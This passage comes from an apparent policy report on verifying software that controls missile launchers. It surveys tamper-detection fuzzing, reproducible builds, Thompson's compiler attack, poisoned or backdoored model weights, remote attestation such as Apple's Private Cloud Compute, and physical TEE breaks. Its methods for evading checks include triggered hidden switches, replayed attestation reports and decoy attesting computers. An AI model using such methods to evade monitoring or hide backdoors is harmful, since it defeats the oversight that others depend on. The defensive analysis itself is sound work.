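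Philippe and d'Errico (2020), in *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, argue that a cheater can alter hardware even below the transistor level. They therefore made a passive neutron sensor whose trustworthiness does not depend on electronics or secret keys.

### Provoking a hidden switch

B can also try to expose a hidden switch by triggering it. Software engineers find bugs by fuzz testing, which means feeding a program random inputs to see what breaks. In differential fuzz testing, they feed the same random inputs to two programs and look for different outputs.

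Vavrek and colleagues adapted this to a radiation detector. Before handing the detector over, the monitor runs a secret sequence of random settings and records the results. When the detector returns, the monitor repeats the sequence. Radioactive decay is random, so two runs never match exactly, even if the detector is unchanged. The researchers calculated a score that should be about 1 if the runs differ only by chance, and much higher if the detector has changed.

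They then acted as a host trying to cheat. Their malicious code duplicated 10% of the gamma rays, so that a warhead with a tenth of its material missing would look complete, but only when the computer's clock showed the hour of the inspection. They altered a shared software library while the analysis program was running but left the program itself unchanged, so hashing its source code would not have revealed the attack. But the clock was among the settings that the monitor randomized. The alarm went off in 38 of 100 tests, and in none with a clean system. A second attack adjusted the total count towards an expected value, and the monitor detected it in 70 of 100 tests.

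This method needs a recording from before the host had access, so a monitor that later thinks of a new attack has no earlier recording to compare a new test with. In *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers*, Li, Vavrek and Peisert (2026) instead compare the returned detector with a "golden copy", a different detector that never left the monitor's laboratory. They used three sodium iodide detectors from two manufacturers, at least one of them from 1985 or earlier, and took 100 thirty-second readings from each with and without malicious code. The code was active only on Sundays, when it gave each gamma ray a 50% chance of being counted twice.

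Honest detectors differed so much from each other that their scores mostly ranged from about 3 to 15. Li and colleagues could hardly see the attack when they plotted the scores in test order. When they plotted them against pulse width, one of the settings they had varied, the honest scores formed a curve and the attacked ones were well above it. This worked for every pair of detectors they tested, including pairs from different manufacturers.

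The result is promising but narrow. The researchers spotted the attack by eye and have no automatic alarm yet. The attack was also large, counting half the gamma rays twice, which is five times the rate in the first study. They have not yet measured how well the method finds smaller changes. Ordinary damage and differences in temperature or background radiation could cause false alarms.

Vavrek and colleagues also point out that malicious code might evade their tests, which used caesium, by activating only when it detects plutonium or weapons-grade uranium. They expect fuzz testing to be of limited use for information barriers, because an instrument that outputs only yes or no gives the monitor little to compare.

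### The charge of "security theater"

Roger Johnston and Jon Warner tested security equipment for weaknesses at Argonne National Laboratory. In *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes*, they argue that much of this equipment could end up as theater, which looks like security but does little to stop a determined cheat. They had studied hundreds of seals and found that most had serious design flaws and were easy to fake. The people who installed and checked the seals almost always lacked the necessary training.

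They are equally critical of information barriers. They think engineers can build one that works reliably and protects secret information, but that the problem of making its result believable when the host builds, controls and operates it "may not be solvable". They also criticize developers for concentrating on software, hidden switches and secure containers, which they do not consider the most likely targets for an attack.

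To support this, they list 25 warning signs of theater, such as wishful thinking and a failure to involve professional sceptics. By their count, 16 typically apply to nuclear seal programmes and 17 to information barriers. Only six apply to the two-person rule, which requires more than one person to be present for sensitive work. These scores are weak evidence, because Johnston and Warner assigned them themselves and admit that others could disagree. Some signs also describe the developers more than the device, and one is that the problem is very difficult. Their practical experience of defeating seals is much more persuasive.

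Defenders of the work can reply that no single measure has to be perfect. Kouzes and colleagues had already accepted that confidence never reaches 100%, however much a state spends, and that politicians must decide how much confidence is enough. Vavrek and colleagues present fuzz testing as one of many tools that together could make cheating too difficult or expensive. Benz and Tolk (2018), in *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment*, propose dividing the instrument into modules, so that the side most concerned about a module can supply it while the other side still trusts it. They believe this could be a major breakthrough, even for equipment with complex programmable parts.

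MacArthur and colleagues add that a host has a political reason not to exploit its position, because most such treaties are reciprocal and it will soon be the monitor. Either side can also veto an instrument it doesn't trust. But MacArthur and colleagues explicitly assume that both sides are committed to the treaty. B can't assume this about A, because A may need to cheat only once.

Johnston and Warner seem right about the instrument that worries them most, which A builds and operates alone. Their case is weaker against an instrument that B helped design and chose at random from a batch. They also concede that even theater can be useful, because it gets inspectors into buildings where they can look around and talk to staff.

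### From a simple detector to an AI chip

A's launchers may run their policy on AI accelerators, chips designed for the arithmetic of neural networks. Random selection also works well for these chips. If A has doctored 40 of its 1,000 launcher computers and B dismantles 100 at random, B has about a 99% chance of picking at least one of the 40. But if A has doctored only one, B's chance of picking it is 10%, and one missile may be enough to start a war.

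B could also anonymously buy a chip of the same model and keep it as a golden copy. This works only if A uses chips that B can buy. It fails if A has forced the manufacturer to put a hidden circuit in every chip, because B's copy would have it too.

The bigger difficulty for B is checking a chip once it has one. An engineer who checked one transistor a second would finish a 6502 in 71 minutes but would need more than 300 years for a chip with ten billion transistors. Machines can work much faster, but finding a hidden circuit in a modern chip is still hard. Chip companies also rarely publish their full designs, so the rule against black boxes usually cannot be followed. Brotz notes that inspectors cannot check programmable parts just by looking at them. They need tools that compare what each stage of a design does with what the previous stage was supposed to do, and many of these tools do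 not exist.

Fuzz testing gets easier if A fixes the order of the arithmetic, because an untampered accelerator then always gives exactly the same output for the same input, and B would not need to separate tampering from noise. But a hidden switch could be triggered by one particular 64-bit number. At a million tests a second, B would need more than 580,000 years to try every 64-bit number.

B's task is also harder because the launcher computers run for years at A's bases, whereas an INF inspection lasted no more than 24 hours and the monitor had to keep track of its equipment only briefly. A could have sole control of the computers again as soon as B's inspectors leave, so B would have to rely on seals most of the time or return without warning to take more samples. A may refuse to give up a computer that has processed secret radar data, just as it would refuse to release an instrument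 that had measured a warhead. The Los Alamos design principle that equipment must hold no secrets once it is switched off could help. A might release the processor if all the sensitive data had been in memory that loses its contents without power.

B also lacks the physical evidence that nuclear inspectors have. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that independent experts can check, and that AI has no equivalent. A missile with three warheads emits more neutrons than a missile with one, whatever its owner claims, but changing software leaves no such trace.

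But B may not need to authenticate the accelerator, because the short program that can block an order to fire does not need a powerful chip. Kütt and Glaser's program takes up about 4,000 bytes, and the blocking program could be a similar size. A could run it on a processor as simple as the 6502, on a separate board between the accelerator and the launcher. A and B could design that board together, and B could dismantle as many randomly chosen copies as it could afford.

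## Reproducible builds: tying the running program to the published source

State B cannot tell from State A's published source whether the program on the launchers was compiled from it, because State A runs the compiler.

Attackers exploited this gap in the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in 2020. They installed malware called SUNSPOT on the company's build system. When the compiler started, SUNSPOT replaced a source file with a doctored one, and restored the original afterwards. SolarWinds signed the result with its own key, and thousands of customers installed it. *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* recommends reproducible builds as the defence.

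### Getting the same file twice

A build is reproducible if anyone who starts with the same source, tools and instructions gets the same program file, bit for bit. Many builds are not, usually for mundane reasons. *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026) identifies timestamps as the main cause, followed by build paths. A compiler may write the time of the build, or the name of the folder that held the source, into the file. Two honest engineers then get different hashes from the same source, and neither can tell whether the other has cheated.

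To avoid this, A would fix the versions of the compiler and every library, replace the build time with an agreed date, and list these settings in the manifest. B's engineers would then recreate the setup on their own computers, compile the source and hash the result. If the hash matches the one in the manifest, compiling the published source, with nothing added, produces A's file.

Debian, a free operating system made of tens of thousands of software packages, does this on a large scale. When Debian builds a package, it records the exact tools it used. Independent computers called rebuilders read that record, recreate the setup, compile the source again and compare the result with the file Debian distributes. In May 2026, Levsen reported that rebuilders could recreate 97.2% of packages for ordinary 64-bit PCs in Debian's next release, and 98.3% of packages that run on any type of processor.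 In an older test system, which builds each package twice under varied conditions, the figure for the same PCs was 95.4%, according to a June copy of the Reproducible Builds project's results page. The rebuilders' figure matters more to B because, as Reproducible Builds (2026) explains in its May report, only an attempt to recreate the distributed files can reveal a compromised build system.

Debian's release team now keeps new packages that nobody can reproduce out of the next release (Gevers 2026, *bits from the release team*). It also blocks packages that used to be reproducible and no longer are, though it allows exceptions. B should allow no exceptions, because A could hide substituted code in a single package that B can't reproduce.

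Tor Browser, which hides its users' identities and locations, has to withstand tampering by governments. Since 2013, its developers have built each release on separate machines and compared the hashes before publishing. If a government secretly altered the build on one developer's computer, the resulting file wouldn't match the others. Tor adds a signature to its Windows installer after the build, which changes the file, so anyone checking it has to strip the signature first. A could avoid this step by keeping its signatures in a separate file.

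The Reproducible Builds project's June 2026 report describes a tool that already lets Debian users require signed confirmation from two independent rebuilders before a package is installed. A's launchers could require confirmation from one rebuilder in each state, but B could then block an urgent repair by refusing to sign.

Reproducibility is harder for AI software, much of which uses Python. Dietrich and colleagues studied 12,180 popular Python releases with two automatic rebuilding tools, according to the Reproducible Builds project's July 2026 report. Only 15.4% of one tool's rebuilds and 19.1% of the other's were identical to the published files. A third program, which ignores differences classed as harmless, accepted 60.2% and 78.9%, respectively, of the rebuilds that started from equivalent source. This looser check may be enough for a company, but B would need to be sure that A could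 not disguise an attack as a harmless difference.

Builds also become harder to repeat as they age. The same report describes an attempt to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that had once been reproducible. The researchers could still build 83% of them, and 94% of those were identical, so about 78% of all the versions were still reproducible. Most failures came from missing software that the build depended on. If A's launchers are to stay in service for 20 years, both states should keep copies of every compiler and library from the first day.

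### What a rebuild would have missed in XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years helping to maintain it, then put a backdoor into two releases in early 2024. On some systems, the backdoor would have let whoever held a secret key run commands through the remote login service. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor in March after noticing that logins were taking about half a second too long.

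The attacker split the backdoor into two parts. The malicious code was in the project's public repository, disguised as damaged files for testing the compression software. The altered build script that extracted it was only in the release archive, the bundle of source files that Debian and others downloaded. Rebuilding the library from that archive would have produced the same backdoor and a matching hash, while rebuilding it from the public repository would have produced a library without the backdoor and with a different hash.

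That difference might not have alarmed anyone, because release archives often contain extra files for innocent reasons. Matching an archive to the repository can also take a lot of work. The Reproducible Builds project summarises a study of 2,984 Python packages in which the usual method, which relies on version labels, seemed to work for 85%. Investigating the rest would have meant going through more than 10.3 million recorded changes. The researchers cut this to under 65,000 by comparing the files' contents.

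A rebuild can expose tampering with the build process, as happened at SolarWinds, but not a backdoor that A has hidden in the source itself. B should therefore rebuild from exactly the files its engineers reviewed, and accept no file whose contents they cannot explain.

### Thompson's compiler

A compiler is also a program that somebody compiled. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, showed how to abuse this. He first changed a compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a second password that he knew. The login program's source remained clean, but anyone who read the compiler's source would have seen the added code.

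Thompson then added a second trick, which made the compiler recognise its own source and insert both tricks into the new compiler. After compiling this version once, he could delete both tricks from the source. Anyone who used the doctored compiler to build a new one from the clean source would still get a compiler containing both tricks. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

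A could use the same method to add a secret launch command to the blocking program. B's rebuild would not reveal it, because B would be using A's doctored compiler and would get the same doctored file, with the same hash.

Wheeler reports that Thompson did try his attack on real users, though the compiler never left his organisation. A bug made the compiler one byte longer each time it compiled itself, and the users noticed the growth. Attacks through programmers' tools have since done harm. In 2015, developers who had used a counterfeit copy of Apple's programming software unknowingly put malicious code into more than 4,000 iPhone and iPad apps, by one security company's estimate.

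### Diverse double-compiling

Wheeler, a software security researcher, developed a test for Thompson's attack from an idea by Henry Spencer. The test uses a second compiler to check the first. Suppose A supplies its compiler's source code and a program file whose hash begins 7f3a, and says the compiler compiled itself. B picks a different compiler that can compile the same source.

1. B compiles the source of A's compiler with B's own compiler. The result has a different hash, say c201, because two compilers rarely translate a program in the same way. But it should behave exactly as the source describes.
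2. B uses this new compiler, c201, to compile the same source again.
3. B compares the result with the file that A supplied. If the file is honest, the hash is 7f3a.

This works because c201 and an untampered copy of A's compiler are compiled from the same source. Their instructions differ, but they do the same job, so they should produce identical files from identical input. If A's file contains Thompson's tricks, the second result will lack them and its hash will differ.

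The compiler must always give the same output for the same input, and B must use the same settings as A. If A built its compiler with an older version, B uses the older version's source in the first step. Wheeler proved the method formally and tried it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and one he had corrupted on purpose.

To defeat the test, A would have to corrupt B's compiler so that it recognised the source of A's compiler and inserted the same tricks. B can choose its compiler in secret after A has handed over the files, or write a new one, and it does all the work on its own computers. Unlike in most of the checks that B needs, A's control of its bases and suppliers helps it very little.

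A pass shows only that A's compiler matches its source. B's engineers still have to read that source, which might openly do something harmful.

### Starting from 357 bytes

B could also avoid relying on any large compiler that someone else built. Bootstrapping projects start with a program so small that a person can check every byte, and use it to build a slightly more capable one. They repeat this until they have a modern compiler. In 2023, the developers of GNU Guix, another free operating system, announced a chain that starts with a 357-byte program that turns hexadecimal digits into a program file. Later stages include GNU Mes, a simple C compiler, and finally GCC.

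Developers have checked GNU Mes by diverse double-compiling. They built it on three operating systems with three major versions of GCC and got identical files each time. Wheeler welcomes the result but thinks it adds only limited confidence, because all three builds used GCC and shared many other components. Two hostile states could more easily arrange real diversity, since each could bring a compiler that the other had never had access to.

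The first 357 bytes still run on a processor and usually an operating system. Thompson warned that a well-hidden flaw in a processor's microcode, its lowest level of instructions, would be "almost impossible to detect". B can reduce this risk by repeating the whole chain on several unrelated types of processor.

The blocking program may not need any of this. At about 4,000 bytes on a chip like the 6502, it would contain roughly 2,000 instructions, so B's engineers could read the finished program file directly and would not have to trust a compiler.

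### Weights that nobody can rebuild cheaply

Training a neural network is the equivalent of compiling a program, but repeating it rarely gives the same weights. Each of the many small training steps starts from the weights the last one produced, so if a single sum rounds differently in the first step, all later steps start from slightly different numbers, and the gap can grow. Large training runs spread the work over thousands of chips, which may add their results in a different order each time and so round them differently. Chips also fail, and engineers change settings during a run. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, add that retraining a large model just to check it would cost too much.

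Training is easier to repeat exactly for small networks. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh showed in 2024 that a second party could do this on a different type of NVIDIA chip if the trainer recorded how certain numbers had been rounded. Their largest model had 117 million weights. A network that only judges radar tracks could be smaller, so B might be able to retrain it if A handed over the data.

For larger models, A could keep a record of the training instead. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed in 2023 that a developer save the training data and regular copies of the weights, so that a checker could rerun selected stretches of the training and allow for small differences. But if A inserted poisoned data into one of 1,000 stretches and B reran 50 at random, B would have a 5% chance of rerunning the poisoned one.

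AICert, a prototype that Aguirre and Millet describe, produces evidence of how a model was trained as the training happens. It uses a Trusted Platform Module, a security component found in most servers, to record hashes of the software that starts the machine, then of the training code and data, and finally of the finished weights. The module signs a certificate that links these hashes. Anyone with the data can confirm that its hash matches the one in the certificate.

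The 2024 prototype covered only fine-tuning, meaning further training of an existing model. It ran only on Microsoft's Azure cloud with public data, and nobody outside the project had audited it. Aguirre and Millet suggest that such a certificate could show that fine-tuning had introduced no backdoor, but they concede that the project did not yet address poisoned data. The certificate can identify the dataset, but someone must still check that data for poisoning. If the fine-tuning ran on A's own servers, B would also have to trust a security module that A controls.

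B may not need provenance, the record of where the weights came from, to confirm which network A is using, since the published hash identifies the weights however A trained them. Provenance matters when B wants to know what might be hidden in the weights, because a reliable list of the training data would let B's engineers look for examples that teach the network to obey a secret signal. It also matters if A has promised to retrain the network only by a disclosed method, because each new version will have a new hash. If the blocking program works and nothing can bypass it, B has much less reason to care what is hidden in the weights or how A retrains them.

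### When the source is secret

If A refuses to show B the source, the two states could rebuild the program in a room they control together. They would use a computer that B picked at random from a batch, as with the warhead instruments, and disconnect it from every network. B's engineers would install a compiler that both sides had checked. A's engineers would load the secret source, and the computer would compile it and display only the hash of the finished program.

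A would keep the computer afterwards, or both sides could watch its memory and disks being destroyed. B would leave with the hash and compare it with the hashes of the programs in the launchers. A should add a long random string to the program before the build, as it would before hashing any short secret file.

B would then know that the launchers' program came from the source in the room, but not what that source does. Before the build, the two sides could run an agreed analysis program on the source to get a yes-or-no answer on whether every order to fire passes through the published blocking program. Alternatively, A could let a few of B's engineers read the source in the room without taking notes, though they would still remember some of it.

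Britain has tried something similar with the Chinese company Huawei. From 2010, staff with British security clearance examined the source code of Huawei's telecoms equipment at a centre that Huawei owned in Banbury. These reviewers had the access that B would want. But in the late 2010s, the centre's oversight board warned that it could not be confident that the programs running in British networks were built from this code, because Huawei's build process was too unreliable to reproduce them.

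Kettle, Arko and Asad's 2026 build system, could replace some of the guards with hardware. According to the Reproducible Builds project, it runs the compiler inside a trusted execution environment, so the machine's owner never sees the source in readable form. The chip signs a statement listing the hashes of the source version, the tools and the finished program. A could therefore have its secret source compiled on a computer in B's territory. But A would have to trust that B's laboratories couldn't extract the source from the chip, and both states would have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

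## Remote attestation at work: Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Once State B has rebuilt the published source, it knows the hash of the program that State A's launchers should be running. It still needs evidence of what each launcher has loaded. Remote attestation gets this evidence from the launcher's own computer.

Apple uses remote attestation in Private Cloud Compute (PCC), a service for requests too demanding for the AI models on an iPhone. Apple promises that nobody but the user, not even Apple's staff, can see the data in a request. *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's description of the original 2024 design, points out that users of cloud AI have no widely available way to confirm what software a server is running. PCC's servers therefore have to prove what they are running before a phone sends them anything.

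### How a computer reports what it has loaded

When a launcher's computer starts, it first runs a small program that the manufacturer has put permanently in the chip. Before starting the next program, the first program hashes it and records the hash in a protected register, a small store inside the chip. Each program does the same for the one after it, up to the operating system and the launch policy. Engineers call this measured boot. A malicious program can't hide its own hash, because the hash is recorded before the program starts.

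Software can only add to the register, not write to it directly. To add a hash, the chip joins it to the register's current value, hashes the pair, and stores the result. If the boot program, operating system and policy have hashes b, o and p, and the register starts at 0, it ends at H(H(H(0, b), o), p), where H is the hash function. If A loads a different policy, the register ends at a different value, and A cannot feasibly find an extra entry that would bring it back to the expected one. Only a restart resets the register, and the measurements then begin again.

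Measured boot only keeps a record. PCC also uses secure boot, which blocks any program without an approved signature. Apple signs a list of everything that may run on a particular server, and nobody can add to the list while the server is running.

To read the record, B sends the launcher a challenge, a long random number it has never used before. The chip signs a report containing this number and the register's value, using a key that cannot leave the chip. Without the challenge, A could save one accurate report and resend it for years. An early version of Meta's similar service for WhatsApp had a gap of this kind. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), an audit by the security firm Trail of Bits, rates the lack of "freshness guarantees" as a high-severity flaw. CyberInsider (2026) reports that Meta dealt with all 28 of the audit's findings before release.

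*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three checks for the recipient of such a report. In the launcher case, B would trace the signature through a chain of certificates, each authenticating the next key, to the chip manufacturer's root key. B would then compare the register's value with a reference value calculated from its own rebuild, and confirm that the report contains the number B has just sent.

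If the report passes, B has good evidence that a genuine chip loaded the agreed software. However, *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) warns that this software may still have flaws or backdoors.

The report also omits anything the chip did not measure. The first lesson in Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) is never to trust data outside the measurement. If a launcher measures its policy but reads the alert level from a separate file, A could edit that file and still pass every check. PCC has settings and files that operators can use to manage a server between restarts, according to the contents list of Apple's security guide, which ConductAtlas captured in July 2026. B should require the launchers to measure every such setting and to send a new report whenever one changes.

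A passing report can also go out of date within minutes. A could answer a challenge at noon, restart the launcher with another policy a minute later, and fire before B asks again. PCC protects a phone against a similar switch by using the server's report to certify an encryption key. The phone encrypts its request so that only a server with an approved report can read it, which prevents Apple from having one server pass the check and another process the request. B has no secret request to encrypt, so A could keep a computer running the disclosed policy at each site to answer challenges while a different computer controls the missile.

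### What Apple adds to attestation

A phone checks hashes against a transparency log, where Apple publishes the hash of every release. Apple can add to the log but cannot secretly rewrite it. If Apple instead sent each phone a private list, it could add the hash of a spying version to one person's list.

The log is a growing hash tree. Suppose B saves the root when the log has 1,000 entries. When the log reaches 1,200, the operator must supply a few intermediate hashes from which B can recompute both the old root and the new one. If the operator has altered or deleted any of the first 1,000 entries, it cannot find hashes that produce both roots.

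An operator could still keep two logs and show each to different people. Observers can catch this by comparing the roots they have received, but many systems trust the operator instead. Web browsers use similar logs for website certificates, and Sachde notes that they don't check that every certificate they encounter is in the log. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* explains that Apple gives researchers a tool to test whether its log is consistent. B should itself test the log of launcher policies and compare roots with other states.

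An iPhone sends data only to servers whose measurements match a release in the log. Apple also publishes the program files for each release, and researchers can run them on a Mac, modify them and earn rewards for finding serious flaws. But Apple releases the source code for only some parts. The flyingpenguin blog post *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff* objects that outsiders cannot rebuild the program files. The objection is fair, although researchers can still examine the files.

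Apple allows itself up to 90 days after logging a release to publish its files, so a phone may send data to software that no outsider has examined. Because of the log, Apple cannot later deny having approved that software, which should deter a company that depends on its customers' trust. But A could log a first-strike policy and use it within hours, and the log would only preserve the evidence. B would need launchers that cannot run a new policy until B's engineers have examined it.

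Apple also assumes that a skilled attacker with physical access could break into some of its servers, and tries to stop the attacker from steering one person's requests to them. An outside company relays each request, which hides the phone's internet address. The request carries a single-use token that Apple signed but cannot link to a user. Apple's load balancer then picks a group of servers to handle the request without knowing whose it is, and the phone encrypts the request only for that group. To read a chosen person's data, an attacker would have to compromise much of the system, which someone would probably notice.

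This works for privacy because a break-in at 1% of the servers exposes only a small, random share of requests. But 1% of the 1,000 launchers is ten missiles, and A chooses where they land. B also gains little from hiding which launcher it is challenging. However, a challenge takes almost no effort, so B can send one to every launcher, whereas dismantling a random sample would leave some unchecked.

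### Running on another company's machines

On June 8, 2026, Apple announced that some PCC requests would run in Google's data centres (MacRumors, *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers*, 2026). These servers have Intel processors, NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs) that do most of the AI computing, and Google's Titan chip, which helps protect the startup process. This is closer to the launcher case, because Google owns the machines but phones accept only software that Apple has approved.

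Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two safeguards that B could copy. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the service, which makes it harder for anyone to secretly add another machine. Apple also requires attestation to use at least two roots of trust from independent suppliers for any component that could leak user data if compromised. An attacker who obtains one supplier's signing key still cannot produce an acceptable report.

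*Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) reports that Apple and Google also built open-source software for the layer that manages the protected systems. Apple requires that outsiders be able to check this layer. Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) reports that Apple considers TEEs insufficient without measures such as public logs and supply-chain checks. Apple was still phasing in the full set of protections during a preview that summer.

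Two suppliers may be separate companies and still be subject to the same government. Intel, NVIDIA and Google are all American. If A were the United States, B would want at least one root of trust from a supplier that the US government could not compel. A would then worry that B's chip might be used to spy on it, the same problem that warhead inspectors faced with their instruments.

Google's service, Private AI Compute, offered less proof in its initial release. An external auditor had validated the design, and Google left further attestation for later. B should not accept a similar assurance from an auditor A had hired, because it would not show what A installed afterwards.

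### Tying a model to its test results

PCC lets a phone check which software is running, but not how a model performed in a safety test. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol that links the running model to its test results when the developer won't reveal the model and the auditor won't reveal the test questions.

1. A TEE starts, creates a fresh encryption key and attests to it. The developer encrypts the model with that key and the auditor does the same with the test, so neither sees the other's files.
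2. The TEE runs the test and produces one overall result. It signs a statement that ties this result to the hashes of the model, the test program and the test data, and publishes the statement in a transparency log.
3. When the developer later loads the model for public use, the TEE hashes it and stops if the hash differs from the one in the log. Each answer then comes with a signed statement linking the model, the test result, the question and the answer.

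A and B could use this to test a policy that A supplies but B cannot read. B would supply 10,000 attack scenarios that A could not study in advance, and the log would show how often the policy fired first. After the test, each launcher could produce a signed receipt for every decision, linking the tested policy to the radar track it received and the order it gave. B could use the receipts to investigate a suspicious launch, but only after it happened, and the receipts would not show whether the radar track was real.

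Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's servers and used it to run a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a Meta model with eight billion weights, on three standard tests with 500 prompts each. The compressed model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version on a GPU. The protocol has an optional step in which a TEE certifies that a compressed model came from a particular original, which could let a developer test the compressed version and deploy the original. B should refuse that option and insist on a test of the exact file that A will deploy, since rounding alone can change a launcher's decision.

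The prototype was also slow, mainly because Amazon's TEE could use only ordinary processors (CPUs).

| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost of 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed model, CPU with TEE | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Compressed model, same number of CPU cores, no TEE | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| Uncompressed model, GPU, no TEE | 202 | $0.12 |

The TEE reduced speed by only about 10%, but it more than doubled the cost because it required renting a larger machine. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times the cost of a GPU is for a CPU without a TEE. With the TEE, the cost is about 48 times that of a GPU, based on the prices in the table. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on GPUs with built-in protection to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times.

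Their protocol's other main limit is that both parties must trust the hardware's maker, in this case Amazon, which also runs the servers. They suggest running the protocol on TEEs from several makers, so that each party can choose which one to trust. But every extra TEE holds another copy of the secret files, and a flaw in any one TEE could expose A's policy and B's test.

### How far protected hardware has scaled

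Large models need several GPUs, and each connection between them is another place to intercept or alter data. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues wrote that protected GPUs had no multi-GPU support. At the time, NVIDIA was introducing a mode that put eight Hopper GPUs inside one protected system but left the fast links between them unencrypted. NVIDIA designed its next generation, Blackwell, to encrypt those links too.

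Protection no longer slows a single GPU much. In a 2024 benchmark on Hopper chips, Zhu and colleagues found that it slowed typical language-model requests by less than 10%, mostly because data entering and leaving the GPU had to be encrypted. NVIDIA confirms that PCC's servers at Google use protected Blackwell GPUs, so a major consumer service now uses the technology. Neither Apple's nor Google's announcement gives the slowdown on these servers or the number of GPUs that share a model.

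A job can also involve several servers. In PCC, one server can check another's attestation on the phone's behalf, according to the contents list that ConductAtlas captured. The phone then depends on the first server's checking program as well. B would face this problem if A ran all 1,000 launchers from one large model in a data centre. A small policy on a single chip at each launcher would be easier to attest.

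### When the operator is the suspect

An iPhone user still has to trust Apple in several roles. Apple designed the original servers' chips and certifies their keys. It runs those servers, signs the software for all of them, and makes the phone that does the checking. If Apple cheated in several of these roles at once, it could defeat much of the system.

The hardware checks are the first safeguard that B would lose. Apple takes detailed images of each server's components at the factory, seals the server with a tamper switch and examines it again in the data centre. Several Apple teams compare the records, and an outside observer monitors the process. Apple also publishes regular audit reports on how it sets up the servers. These checks can expose a thief or a dishonest supplier because Apple wants to find one, but at the launchers the inspector would be A, the party that B needs to check.

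The certificate chain also fails if A makes the chips or can compel the company that does. A manufacturer can certify any key, including one inside a program that imitates a chip and answers every challenge correctly while the launcher runs something else. Even if an independent company made the chips, A could try to extract a genuine key in its own laboratories.

Software approval would also give B no assurance if A took over Apple's role, because A could approve a first-strike policy. B can instead keep its own list of reference values. The log remains useful as long as B keeps copies of its roots. B can also check the program files to confirm that the launchers lack remote login and debugging tools, which Apple removed from PCC to restrict its own staff.

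An iPhone user relies on Apple's phone to check Apple's servers, although Apple has published source code for the checking software. B is better off in this respect because it can write its own checking program and run it on its own computers.

But a phone can protect its owner by withholding data, and B has nothing to withhold that would stop a launch. To get the same protection, A and B would have to put the check at the missile. The circuit board they designed together could require a fresh attestation before passing on any order to fire. If A then swapped the policy, the launcher would stop working, as long as the attestation was genuine and every order to the missile had to go through that board.

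## Attestation when the state being checked owns the machine

The circuit board that State A and State B designed together can stop a swapped policy only if the attestation report it checks is true. To trust a report, B has to believe that the chip's design does what its designer claims and that the factory built exactly that design. B also has to believe that only the chip holds its signing key, that no government has compelled the manufacturer, and that nobody has tampered with the machine.

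Cloud customers already accept similar conditions. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) write in *AMD SEV-SNP* that users of the TEE in AMD's server processors trust AMD to have put no backdoor in the silicon and to guard its root keys, and trust whoever houses the server not to attack it physically. These conditions are reasonable for a customer worried about hackers or a dishonest employee at the cloud company. Such attackers can't change how the chips are made, and few could work on one undisturbed for a week, but A can try to break every one of the conditions.

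### How a state can break each condition

If a company under A's control designs the chip, A can have the company add a circuit that signs any hash A chooses. Buying the chip from a neutral country may not help. In 2020, Greg Miller reported in The Washington Post that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, in 1970. The company sold to more than 120 countries, and the agencies rigged its machines in order to read customers' messages.

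Even if a chip's design hasn't been tampered with, an engineer under orders at the factory could add a few transistors to the several billion already there. Becker and colleagues showed in 2013 that a factory could even sabotage a circuit without changing its visible layout. A may own a chip factory, whereas a rogue technician at a cloud company would have no access to one.

The signing key should exist only inside the chip. However, the manufacturer has to vouch for it, and Sakurai (2026) notes in *TEE Anchor* that the manufacturer knows either the key or the secret that produces it. AMD also offers cloud companies another type of key, which it derives from seeds it keeps. With a copy of such a seed, A could sign reports far from any launcher. A government with power over AMD could demand the seed, which a criminal would have to steal.

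*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, suggests that the US government could use a national security letter to force Intel or AMD to hand over signing keys, though it acknowledges that this is speculation. These letters demand records and forbid the recipient to tell anyone, and the government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. Because a letter covers only records, an American court might well refuse to enforce a demand for keys. That offers B little protection if A is a different state with different courts, or a state that ignores its own courts.

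Tampering is easiest for A. In the cloud, the company that houses a server usually also runs its software. Asad and colleagues point out that TEEs are designed to withstand attacks from this company's software but rely on the company to secure the building. That works for Google, whose guards keep strangers away from the machines, but the guards at the launchers work for A and would not stop it from tampering.

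### What researchers showed in autumn 2025

In autumn 2025, university researchers disclosed three ways to break TEEs with physical access to the server.

| Finding | Protection broken | Processors affected |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX | Third-generation Intel Xeon |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Third-generation Intel Xeon; older AMD server chips |
| TEE.fail | Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, NVIDIA Confidential Computing | Fourth- and fifth-generation Intel Xeon, Intel Xeon 6, recent AMD server chips; NVIDIA GPUs indirectly |

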